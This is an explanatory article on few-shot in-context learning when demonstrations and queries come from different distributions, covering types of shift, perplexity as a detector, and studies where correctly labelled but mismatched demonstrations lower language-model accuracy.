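# Few-shot in-context learning with out-of-distribution demonstrations

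## In-context learning, demonstrations and distribution shift

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's ability to adapt to a task from examples in its prompt (the text it is given to continue). The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. For example, if a prompt contains two film reviews, each followed by the label "Positive" or "Negative", and then a third review without a label, a capable model will usually supply the missing label, even if its developers didn't train it to classify film reviews.

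Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a system learns from and the data it is later used on. Researchers first studied it in systems that learn by changing their weights. In ICL, the mismatch can occur within a single prompt, when the examples come from one kind of text and the question from another.

### A two-shot prompt

Here is a complete prompt with two labelled reviews and an unlabelled one:

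```
Review: The plot drags and the jokes fall flat.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: You will love every minute of this film.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: The acting is superb and the ending surprised me.
Sentiment:
```

Each labelled review is a demonstration, an input-output pair that comes before the test question. The last review is the query, the input the model must answer. A prompt with k demonstrations is k-shot, so this one is two-shot. Without the demonstrations, it would be zero-shot and would normally need an instruction, such as a request to say whether the review is positive or negative.

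Some papers call demonstrations "exemplars". Schoch and Ji (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, a survey of how the choice of examples affects ICL, point out that "few-shot prompting" can mean either ICL or methods that, unlike ICL, retrain the model. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, use "in-context learning" more widely, for any case in which earlier text improves the prediction of later text, including following an instruction or working out what a pronoun refers to. Learning from demonstrations is a narrow part of that spectrum, though researchers have studied it the most.

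A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how to classify a review by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token and choosing the larger. Suppose that after the final "Sentiment:" the model gives 0.60 to "Positive", 0.15 to "Negative" and the remaining 0.25 to all other tokens. The answer is "Positive". A researcher who wants the probability of "Positive" when only the two labels are considered divides 0.60 by their sum, 0.75, and gets 0.80. In everyday use, the program just prints a likely next token without an explicit comparison. The probability is still useful because it can fall from 0.80 to 0.55 while the printed answer stays the same.

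A model's label probabilities depend on the whole prompt, including the demonstrations. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Calibrate Before Use* with a two-shot film-review prompt in which they replaced the query with "N/A". An unbiased model would split its probability evenly between the two labels, but OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 61.8% to "Positive". They also changed only the order of sets of four demonstrations from SST-2, a standard collection of labelled film-review sentences. For a small version of GPT-3, reordering could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Every demonstration kept its label, so something besides the labels must have affected accuracy. The model is old, and the size of the effect should not be assumed to hold for current models.

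Few-shot prompting became standard with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested the model with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many.

In LAMBADA, another of the tests Brown and colleagues used, the model must supply the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word is missing. GPT-3 scored 86.4% when they recast the task as filling in a blank and put several completed passages first, compared with 76.2% zero-shot. With only one demonstration, it scored 72.5%, which is worse than zero-shot. They suggested that the models may need several examples to recognise the pattern. Demonstrations can therefore convey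 the form of the answer as well as which answer goes with which input, though one demonstration may be too few to do this.

### What it means to come from a different distribution

A data source, such as a website from which someone draws reviews at random, produces pairs of a review and its correct label. Some pairs appear often, but most are rare. The source's distribution specifies how often each possible pair appears. Two samples come from different distributions when their sources produce at least some pairs at different rates.

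*Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses P for the source of the demonstrations and Q for the source of the query. P(x, y) is the probability of drawing the input x together with the label y from the demonstration source, and Q(x, y) is the same probability for the query source. There is a shift when P(x, y) and Q(x, y) differ for at least one pair. The sources may differ in which inputs appear, in which label goes with a given input, or in both. A demonstration from a source other than the query's is called out-of-distribution (OOD), although some papers use the term relative to the model's training data instead.

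A distribution describes a source of reviews, and a single review does not reveal it. Suppose that 1% of the reviews on one site are Shakespearean pastiche, and 50% on another. A review that begins "Thou wilt love" is far more probable on the second site, even if both sites would label it "Positive". But two reviews drawn independently from the first site will still both be pastiche about once in 10,000 times. Two odd-looking demonstrations are therefore weak proof of a shift, and studying one requires knowing or controlling where the examples came from.

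Much of the early evidence on ICL comes from experiments designed without distribution shift. For each test question, Brown and colleagues drew the demonstrations at random from the training set of the same task, so demonstrations and query came from roughly the same distribution. According to Zhu and colleagues, most theoretical models of ICL also treat the demonstrations as independent draws from the query's distribution. This assumption is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves open what happens when it doesn't hold.

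### The same labels in another style

Now change the example so that the two demonstrations are in Shakespearean English and the query stays as it was:

```
Review: The plot doth drag, and all its jests fall flat.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: Thou wilt love each minute of this film.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: The acting is superb and the ending surprised me.
Sentiment:
```

Out-of-distribution demonstrations with correct labels might change the model's answer, or only the probability it assigns to that answer. Accuracy over many queries might fall or even rise. The demonstrations might also change how the model responds to edits to the query, such as making it longer or adding a "not".

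One could argue that the model's answers should not change, because the task and label words are the same and a person who can follow the old-fashioned English would answer as before. But the model computes what is likely to come next in the document as a whole, and a document that switches style between its second and third entries is unusual. Both arguments are about what a model ought to do, so they don't settle whether its answers actually change.

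In an early test, *DecodingTrust* (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 queries from SST-2 that a paraphrasing program had rewritten in several styles, including Shakespearean English. The queries kept their original labels. The test compared eight-shot prompts with demonstrations in ordinary modern English to prompts with demonstrations in the same style as the query.

| Accuracy on Shakespearean queries | No demonstrations | Modern demonstrations | Shakespearean demonstrations |
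|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.6% | 67.7% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.1% | 86.8% | 87.7% |

Style mattered, at least for the weaker model. Demonstrations in the wrong style improved GPT-3.5's score by about three points, and demonstrations in the right style improved it by almost ten. For GPT-4 the gap between the two was about one point, which may be noise, since *DecodingTrust* reported roughly that much spread over its three trials. The test also assumes that rewriting a sentence preserves its sentiment. With no demonstrations, GPT-4 scored 94.4% on the original sentences and 83.1% on the rewritten ones. Harder language may account for the drop, but a paraphrase can also lose the original sentiment, which makes the old label wrong. *aiXamine* (2025), a service for checking the safety and security of language models, still includes the Shakespearean rewrites among its measures of robustness.

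*DecodingTrust* changed the style of the inputs and meant to preserve their content. In a harsher experiment, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the input of each demonstration with a random sentence from an unrelated body of text, but kept the format and the set of possible labels. Accuracy fell by 3 to 16 percentage points in most of the models. This is good evidence that the input text of a demonstration matters, but weaker evidence about the Shakespearean prompt, since a random sentence has no correct label for the task. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that accuracy can fall even when the demonstrations are labeled correctly.

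### Attention and hidden states

The style of one review can affect the answer about another only if information moves between them. Most of today's large language models are transformers, which move information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. When the network processes a token, it weights each earlier token by relevance and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. In the transformer chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Here "it" refers to the chicken, but if "tired" is changed to "wide", it refers to the road. A model that works from left to right has not yet reached that word when it processes "it", and in their illustration attention puts heavy weight on both "chicken" and "road". In the sentiment prompt, attention lets the computation at the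 final "Sentiment:" draw on the query and on the earlier reviews and their labels. Because information moves only forwards, the demonstrations can alter how the network processes every word of the query, but not the other way round.

A hidden state is the list of numbers that the network holds for one token at one stage of this computation. It starts as a stored entry that is the same wherever the token occurs. It then passes through a dozen to around a hundred layers, each of which adds something to it, including what attention has gathered from other tokens. After the last layer, the hidden state for "superb" reflects the text that came before it, and the network turns the hidden state at the end of the prompt into probabilities for the next token. Replacing modern demonstrations with Shakespearean ones doesn't change the weights, but it can change the hidden states throughout the query.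 If the answer remains "Positive", a researcher who records only answers would miss this change.

### Demonstrations written once and reused

People often write demonstrations once and then use them on inputs they did not foresee. Zhao and colleagues observed in 2021 that users of GPT-3 typically designed their prompts by hand. Software can now choose the demonstrations instead, and Jurafsky and Martin describe tools that search for the set that scores best on a sample of labelled test cases. Either way, the choice reflects the inputs available at the time. Many applications also have a system prompt, a fixed text that the software silently puts before the user's input. If a developer includes demonstrations in it, they will precede every future query.

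Suppose a shop builds a prompt to sort customer feedback, using two correctly labeled kettle reviews as demonstrations. Within a year, the shop may be using the same prompt to sort complaints about deliveries, one-line messages full of slang, and sarcastic posts that staff have copied from social media. The demonstrations have not changed, and their labels are still correct.

In other cases the prompt's author knows about the mismatch from the start but cannot avoid it. *Adapt in Contexts* (2023), a study of how to adapt language models to new subject areas, considers the case where the target area has no labelled examples, so demonstrations must come from another area. A common remedy is retrieval, in which a program searches a large database of labelled examples for those most similar to each query and puts them in the prompt. Retrieved demonstrations can work much better than random ones,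 but Zhu and colleagues stress that the database may follow a different distribution from the queries. For example, a search can find a review that closely resembles the query, but the people who labelled it may have used a different cutoff between positive and negative.

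## Which distribution has shifted

Text can be out-of-distribution only relative to some source. In ICL, that source could be P, which the demonstrations come from, Q, which the query comes from, or R, the pretraining data. A demonstration can match Q but be unlike anything in R, or resemble text in R without matching Q, so "out-of-distribution demonstration" is ambiguous unless the writer names the source.

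Notation varies between papers. In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) use P for the source of pretraining tasks and Q for the source of test tasks. They write a prediction as f(ρ, x), with separate symbols for the demonstrations (ρ) and the query (x), but they draw both from the same task within any one prompt. Their results therefore concern a shift between pretraining and the prompt, not one between the demonstrations and the query.

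### Six combinations

Suppose some companies write their support tickets in private codes that no model has seen. Depending on the prompt, there may be a shift from pretraining, a shift between demonstrations and query, both, or neither.

| Demonstrations | Query | Shift from pretraining | Shift within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern film reviews | Modern film review | No | No |
| Shakespearean film reviews | Modern film review | No | Yes |
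| Tickets in private codes | Ticket in the same codes | Yes, in both | No |
| Tickets in plain English | Ticket in private codes | Yes, in the query | Yes |
| Tickets in private codes | Ticket in plain English | Yes, in the demonstrations | Yes |
| Tickets in one company's codes | Ticket in another company's codes | Yes, in both | Yes |

The row with Shakespearean reviews is based on the assumption that training on much of the web includes enough Elizabethan English to make the style familiar to the model.

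A forecasting experiment shows why it matters which distribution the demonstrations are compared with. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) describes a model of numerical series, rather than language, that was trained on some subject areas and tested on others. The demonstrations came either from the query's own area, which was new to the model, or from the training areas. The model did best with demonstrations from the query's area, and random changes to those demonstrations made it worse. The most useful demonstrations were out-of-distribution relative to the training data, so a general rule against out-of-distribution demonstrations would have led to the wrong choice.

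"Familiar" needs some care too. Film reviews are a tiny part of any pretraining collection, so P and R always differ in the strict sense that some pairs appear at different rates. What matters more is coverage, or how much of the prompt's material the pretraining data contained. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) gives a measure for cases where both distributions are known:

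error on test tasks ≤ M × error on pretraining tasks

Here M is the largest ratio, over all tasks, of a task's probability at test time to its probability in pretraining. If a kind of task makes up 1% of pretraining and 50% of the test, M is at least 50, so an average pretraining error of 0.01 gives an upper bound on the test error of at least 0.5. If pretraining never included the task, M is infinite and there is no guarantee. The model may still do well, because the inequality only limits how large the error can be.

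### What can change between two sources

The joint probability of an input x and a label y factors in two ways: P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y). P(y|x) is the probability of the label given the input, and P(x|y) is the probability of the input given the label. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the input distribution changes (P(x) ≠ Q(x)) but the labelling rule does not (P(y|x) = Q(y|x)). For example, the demonstrations might be kettle reviews and the query a film review, with the same standard of praise applying to both. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes covariate shift as a common assumption in research on out-of-distribution generalisation.

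In label shift, the proportions of the labels change (P(y) ≠ Q(y)), but the distribution of texts within each label does not (P(x|y) = Q(x|y)). Suppose that 80% of messages in a complaints inbox are negative, compared with 50% of general feedback, and that "It does the job" makes up 2% of negative messages and 1% of positive ones in both places. This message then has an 89% chance of being negative in the inbox and a 67% chance in general feedback. Label shift can therefore change P(y|x) for ambiguous texts, even though people write and judge messages as before. If every text has only one possible label, P(y|x) stays fixed and label shift is a special case of covariate shift.

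Concept shift is a change in the labelling rule, so that P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. "This film is sick" would be a complaint in one source and praise in the other.

A task shift occurs when the rules in test prompts come from a different collection than the rules in pretraining, written R(h) ≠ Q(h), where h is a rule that assigns labels to inputs. For example, a model that saw only sentiment and topic labels in pretraining may have to label reviews by whether they contain an even number of words. A change of rule from one prompt to the next is not a task shift if both rules come from the pretraining collection, since demonstrations are there to show the model which rule applies.

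Instruction shift, or format shift, changes how the prompt expresses the rule but not the rule itself. If i is the instruction, then R(i|h) ≠ Q(i|h). *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) studies the extreme case of an "unsupported" instruction, one that pretraining never paired with the intended task. Its example is the Indian English request "please revert with the numbers", where "revert" means "reply". The word may be common in a model's pretraining data, mostly in programming, where it means "undo", but the data never pairs it with the task of writing a reply.

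Tong and colleagues also distinguish instructions by where they appear. A prompt can state an instruction once, repeat it in every demonstration, or word it differently each time. Each arrangement can use supported or unsupported instructions, which makes six formats. In a seventh, typos corrupt some copies of a familiar template. The arrangement matters because, in their model, repeated copies of one instruction count as a single piece of evidence about the task, while each differently worded instruction counts separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists changes in tool interfaces, safety policies and goals as further shifts that a language model in use may face.

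Authors disagree on some of the names. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, classify task shift as a kind of concept shift and include in it the case where the prompt's labels contain random errors that were absent in pretraining. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, treat a change in such errors as a separate category from input shift and task shift. A full description has to give both the type of shift and the two sources that differ, because "covariate shift" alone could mean that the prompt differs from pretraining or that the query differs from the demonstrations.

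### Structured change and random noise

A structured change moves inputs along a dimension that a researcher can name and control, such as style, subject, length or negation. Rewriting inputs in Shakespearean English is one example. Random noise, such as scattered typing errors, alters each input separately, with no common direction.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) tests an unusually clean case of noise. It trains a language model from scratch on TinyStories, short stories written by GPT-4 that should contain essentially no typos, and then puts one typo into each of a chosen percentage of words without changing the length of the text. The model reads one character at a time, so typos can't change how the text is divided into tokens. The amount of noise can be controlled, but the noise has no direction, because two stories with typos in 20% of their words may have no altered letters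 in common.

The border is not sharp, because a misspelling repeated in every demonstration is a regular feature of the prompt, and a model could treat it as a convention. Tong and colleagues distinguish a private label repeated in every record, such as "operation: Atlas", from assorted misspellings of "sentiment". In their analysis, additional demonstrations overcome a consistent oddity more reliably than oddities that vary. But neither kind of change is harder to overcome in general. In Demir and Doğan's regression model, additional demonstrations reduce the harm from noisier labels but not the harm from a change in the spread of the inputs.

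### Five hard cases

The Shakespearean paraphrase is a covariate shift between demonstrations and query if the rewriting keeps the sentiment. Otherwise, the labelling rule has changed as well. Covariate shift also requires P(y|x) and Q(y|x) to agree, but if all demonstrations are Shakespearean and all queries are modern, no text occurs in both sources, and P(y|x) is undefined for a modern text. The claim that the rule is the same therefore rests on a standard from outside the data, usually the answer a competent reader would give. Qiu and colleagues use the term "contextual evidence shift" for the effect of edits that preserve the task. Their term describes the evidence from which the model infers its answer, while "covariate shift" describes the data, so the two are compatible.

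Now suppose that the query is "The acting is not superb" and that the researcher has correctly changed its label to "Negative". This is another covariate shift, not a concept shift, because the old rule gives the new label to the changed text. It is not label shift either, even if the researcher negates only positive reviews and so produces more negative ones, because negative reviews now read differently and P(x|y) has changed. Negated criticisms are harder to classify. "The jokes do not fall flat" is faint praise, and people may disagree about whether it is positive. If the researcher automatically labels all such sentences "Positive", some concept shift may accompany the covariate shift.

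Flipped labels are harder to classify because the type of shift depends on which answer the researcher counts as correct. Suppose the demonstrations label the dull film "Positive" and the lovable one "Negative", and the query praises the acting. If "Positive" counts as correct, the demonstrations and the query follow opposite rules, which is concept shift within the prompt. If "Negative" counts as correct, both follow the same reversed rule, and the only shift is from pretraining. The prompt is identical in both cases, and only the scoring rule differs. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats this rule as part of the distribution for language models.

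A prompt might demonstrate addition with "×" in place of "+", as in "4 × 5 → 9", and also use "×" in the query. If the symbol is part of the input, there is a concept shift from pretraining, where "4 × 5" normally goes with 20. If the input is just the pair of numbers and the symbol is an instruction, the rule is ordinary addition and the shift is in the instruction. Either way, there is no shift between the demonstrations and the query, though a query written with "+" would create one.

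Tong, Zeng and Zhang have described this case in two ways. Their March paper, *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), calls an instruction correct if it is more probable under the intended task than under every other task, and otherwise incorrect. By that definition, "×" is an incorrect instruction for addition. Their October paper, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, uses "unsupported" instead. The two terms are not equivalent, because if misprints in the pretraining data paired "×" with addition once in a million times, the symbol would be incorrect but supported. The October paper acknowledges that nobody can observe the exact support of a real language model, and it presents its experiment with mismatched operators as an analogue of the theory.

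In the last case, the demonstrations are multiple-choice physics questions, the query is a multiple-choice history question, and every answer is a letter from A to D. If the task is to pick the right option, this is a covariate shift, because each question has the same right answer wherever it appears. If physics and history are separate tasks, the task changes within the prompt. Mao and colleagues can be cited for both readings, because they suggest that a demonstration about sociology and one about cardiology come from rather different processes, but also write that whether two demonstrations share a process depends on one's hypothesis about how the data arise. How finely to divide tasks is a choice, so describing the prompt itself (physics examples, a history question, the same answer letters) is safer than relying on the name of a shift.

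### When the pretraining data are unknown

Comparing demonstrations with a query requires only the prompt and some knowledge of where its parts came from. Comparing either with pretraining requires knowing R, which outsiders rarely do. The typo experiment avoided this problem by using a small model whose training data were fully known, but it is unclear how far the results apply to larger models.

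Another approach is to measure how much the test data overlaps with the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that process both images and text, compares its images with the training data of open models. It concludes with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of such models. This is useful evidence, but it requires access to the training data and a judgement about what counts as overlap, because a training set can lack a particular image and still contain thousands of similar ones.

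When the data are unavailable, researchers sometimes use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

Demir and Doğan hypothesize that high perplexity indicates a shift from pretraining. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the actual tokens, and it equals 4 when each token gets a probability of 1/4. They use this hypothesis to justify treating wrong labels as distribution shift, arguing that wrong answers contradict patterns in the training data and so should have high perplexity. In one of their demonstrations, the answer to a question about the smallest unit of an organ changes from "Cells" to "tissues".

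But perplexity also depends on many other things, including length. The formula averages over tokens, but later tokens have more context and are often easier to predict, so a long text can have a lower perplexity than a short one from the same source. In a short text, a single surprising word can dominate the average. Typos and rare names also raise perplexity without changing the task, even if the model saw the names in training.

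Averaging over tokens can also hide an important change. Suppose a demonstration has 30 tokens, and its one-token label is replaced with a wrong one that is 40 times less probable. The demonstration's perplexity rises by only 13%, and an unusual surname could have the same effect. Conversely, a prompt can consist of simple, predictable sentences and still require a rule that is unfamiliar to the model. High perplexity is a reason to suspect a shift from pretraining, but it does not establish one or identify its type.

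### Three meanings of "prompt shift"

The phrase "prompt shift" has at least three meanings. Tong and colleagues use it to mean the distance between a test prompt and the prompts in pretraining. It can also mean a difference between the demonstrations and the query, which is the meaning used here. A third meaning is a change over time in what users ask.

Mao and colleagues take the term "query shift" from *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023). They use it for a covariate shift inside the prompt, in which the demonstration inputs come from one distribution and the query input from another. They describe two versions from experiments in which small transformers learn numerical functions. In one, the demonstrations have a fixed pattern of positive and negative coordinates and the query has a different pattern, which the model tolerates if the patterns are not too far apart.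 In the other, the query is at right angles to all the demonstrations, and the model predicts zero, with a large error. This is roughly like trying to learn how floor area affects house prices from examples that differ only in age. Mao and colleagues caution that it is unclear how these settings correspond to real language models. The definition covers only inputs, so it excludes a query with a different labelling rule.

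*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) is the largest study of the third meaning. Its method, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of real messages to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first message and response from each of 479,000 English conversations and grouped them by date, region, and type of user, meaning how early a person started and how many messages that person sent per day.

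LENS compares pairs of models after fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's weights. To test a shift from California to Tokyo, for example, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned one model on conversations from California and another, the "oracle", on conversations from Tokyo. Both models answered 100 new prompts from Tokyo, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The researchers did this for 192 pairs of groups and three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

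They also used MAUVE to measure how similar the groups' prompts were. MAUVE compares two collections of text through a model's internal representations, and its score is close to 1 when the collections overlap almost completely and close to 0 when they barely overlap. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

| Groups differ in | Pairs of groups | MAUVE | Oracle better | Shifted model better | Tie |
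|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The study's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the mean of the "oracle better" column. It is the share of head-to-head comparisons lost, not a drop in accuracy. A model can lose most comparisons even if its answers are only slightly worse.

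Perplexity was a poor detector of these shifts. In the study's units, it averaged 0.0086 for random pairs, 0.0100 for different dates and 0.0075 for different types of user, so prompts from a different type of user scored slightly lower than a random sample. The average was higher for different regions, at 0.0186, but the scores varied widely. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that few texts had high perplexity.

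The drift over time is well supported. Prompts became less similar as the gap between their dates grew, and models trained on older prompts tended to lose more often. Later prompts were often longer, with detailed instructions about format. A fixed prompt like the shop's pair of kettle reviews would face this drift, but LENS uses no demonstrations and measures shift relative to the fine-tuning data, so it does not measure the effect on ICL.

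The size of the losses is harder to interpret. Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different dates, yet the losses across user types were twice as large. One possible reason is that the oracle in the date comparisons trained on all the months up to the test, including those available to the model it was compared with, while in the other comparisons the two models trained on separate groups. Seegmiller and Preum describe the change as a covariate shift, but WildChat's responses come from several OpenAI models. If different groups of users tended to use different models, the answers to a given prompt also changed, and part of the loss would be due to concept shift.

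## When correct demonstrations lower accuracy

A shift between the demonstrations and the query can lower accuracy even when every label in the prompt is correct, in which case checking the labels will not reveal the problem. Qiu and colleagues (May 2026) therefore distinguish a demonstration's correctness from its utility.

### Correctness and utility

Let g be the rule that gives each input its right answer. A demonstration (xᵢ, yᵢ) is correct if yᵢ = g(xᵢ). A competent reader can check this from the demonstration alone.

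Utility depends on the rest of the prompt and on the queries. Let D be the set of demonstrations, and let R_Q(D) be the model's expected error on queries from distribution Q after it has read D. In a classification task, this is the share of queries it gets wrong. The utility of demonstration i is

utility of i = R_Q(D without i) − R_Q(D)

A demonstration's utility is the amount by which adding it to a prompt reduces a model's error, so it is negative if the error rises. Suppose that adding the review "I can't say this film is wonderful", correctly labelled "Negative", raises a model's error on ordinary reviews from 8% to 10% but lowers its error on reviews full of negations from 30% to 24%. The demonstration's utility is −0.02 for the ordinary reviews and +0.06 for the negated ones, even though its label is correct.

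The utilities of individual demonstrations can't be summed to get the utility of a group. If two demonstrations are nearly identical, removing either one may leave the error unchanged, so each has a utility of about zero. Removing both could still raise the error a lot.

Few experiments remove demonstrations one at a time. Most compare whole prompts, so the meaning of a drop in accuracy depends on the baseline. A comparison with matching demonstrations shows how much the mismatch lowered accuracy. The set as a whole did harm if accuracy is lower than with no demonstrations. Mismatched demonstrations can easily be less helpful than matching ones and still improve accuracy over a prompt with none.

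### Early tests

The outside-text experiment in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) used 16 demonstrations per prompt, with random sentences as inputs, and lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, did worse on multiple-choice questions with these demonstrations than with none. The paper's explanation is that inputs of the expected kind make the task more like the text prediction the model was trained for. Because random sentences have no correct labels, the experiment could not test correct demonstrations.

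The same study found that giving the original inputs random labels lowered accuracy by only 0 to 5 points, which suggested that labels hardly matter. Later work has narrowed that conclusion. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested hosted models that classify a text by assigning a probability to each listed answer. For each query, a program retrieved similar demonstrations from a pool of labelled texts. When 30% of the pool had wrong but plausible labels, accuracy fell by 7.0 points on TypeSafe's model Jev and by an average of 12.6 points on six others. A wrong label probably lowers accuracy more when its text closely resembles the query.

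*DecodingTrust* (2023) ran an eight-shot test using demonstrations with correct labels and queries in four styles: Shakespearean English, tweets, biblical prose and Romantic poetry. Demonstrations in ordinary modern English never lowered average accuracy below the zero-shot score in any style, and they usually raised it by two or three points. Demonstrations in the query's own style raised accuracy further in the three rarer styles, by more than six points for GPT-3.5 and about one point for GPT-4.

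Demonstrations did lower accuracy in the five-shot domain test. The queries were multiple-choice questions about news from 2020. The demonstrations were either news questions from January 2021 or questions from one of four subjects in MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions.

| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| News | 72.1% | 84.4% |
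| Global facts | 67.9% | 85.1% |
| US foreign policy | 68.0% | 77.6% |
| Moral scenarios | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| Machine learning | 63.6% | 74.7% |

Every kind of demonstration lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy, and machine-learning questions lowered it most. GPT-4's accuracy rose with demonstrations from some subjects and fell slightly with those from others.

The machine-learning demonstrations lowered both models' accuracy, but in different ways that a single accuracy figure doesn't show. GPT-4 declined to answer more of the questions, 19.4% compared with 14.7% without demonstrations, though its accuracy on those it did answer rose from 91% to 93%. GPT-3.5 declined about 16% in both conditions, but its accuracy on the rest fell from 87% to 75%.

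### Edited film reviews

*DecodingTrust* swapped one set of questions for another, so its demonstrations differed in many ways. Qiu and colleagues made smaller changes, using film-review sentences from SST-2 and versions that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. They gave each edited sentence its new correct label. In one pair, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" becomes negative when "can" changes to "can't".

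Each prompt had 32 demonstrations, of which 0, 8, 16, 24 or 32 were edited. The queries were unedited sentences. Every demonstration and query came with an instruction to output only "positive" or "negative", which made the task hard to mistake. The researchers ran each condition 100 times on 15 open models, choosing at random which demonstrations to edit.

As a control, they also replaced the demonstration inputs with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east". If edited reviews lowered accuracy only because fewer ordinary reviews remained, or because the model could no longer identify the task, these irrelevant sentences should lower it at least as much.

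| Accuracy on ordinary queries | No demonstrations | 32 ordinary | 16 edited | 32 edited | 32 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
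| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

(The number in a model's name is roughly its size in billions of parameters. The paper's main text gives 96.4% and 98.2% as the scores of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with unedited demonstrations, but those are the zero-shot scores.)

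Llama-2-7B fell from a perfect score to little better than guessing, even though every label in its prompt was correct. With all 32 demonstrations edited, 12 of the 15 models scored below their own zero-shot accuracy, five of them by less than a point and the other seven by 5 to 40 points.

The harm is not proportional to the number of edited demonstrations. With half of them edited, no model lost more than five points. A few ordinary demonstrations seem to prevent much of the loss. In a separate set of runs, Llama-3.1-8B scored 88.5% with 28 edited demonstrations and 4 ordinary ones, but 66.0% when all were edited.

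For most models that lost accuracy, the irrelevant sentences used as a control did less harm than the edited reviews, as the researchers had hoped. Gemma-4-2B lost 17 points with edited reviews and nothing with irrelevant sentences. But Llama-2-13B did slightly worse with 32 irrelevant sentences than with 32 edited reviews, and Qwen2.5-3B scored two to five points lower with irrelevant sentences than with edited reviews when the researchers replaced 8, 16 or 24 demonstrations. For these two models, disruption of the prompt may be enough to explain the losses.

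The test set is also small. The zero-shot scores are all multiples of 1/110 after rounding, which suggests about 110 test sentences, so each sentence changes accuracy by almost a percentage point. Repeating the experiment 100 times measures how much accuracy varies with the choice of demonstrations, but not how much it would vary with different test sentences.

### Edited queries

Edited reviews might simply be bad examples, perhaps because "I can't say that this is wonderful" is an awkward way to express a view. To test this, Qiu and colleagues gave the models the same prompts but applied the sentiment-reversing edits to the queries too.

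| Accuracy on edited queries | No demonstrations | 32 ordinary | 32 edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.6% | 48.0% | 88.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 79.1% | 45.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6% | 62.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.8% | 80.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemma-4-2B | 52.7% | 46.1% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 46.1% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% |

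On edited queries, ordinary demonstrations do most of the harm. Llama-2-7B answered 93.6% of these queries correctly without demonstrations and 48.0% with 32 ordinary ones. Ordinary demonstrations lowered accuracy in 11 of the 15 models. Edited demonstrations gave higher accuracy than ordinary ones in 11 models, the same accuracy in one and lower accuracy in three. This is the study's best evidence that the mismatch between demonstrations and queries matters, since neither kind of demonstration is good or bad for all queries.

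Mismatch between demonstrations and queries cannot explain every drop in accuracy in the table. Even with all demonstrations edited to match the queries, six models did worse than with none. Gemma-4-2B dropped to 28.8%, and Qwen3.5-2B dropped from 58.2% without demonstrations to 15.8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so these models must have been systematically reversing many answers. The study doesn't explain why correct demonstrations from the query's own distribution lowered accuracy so much.

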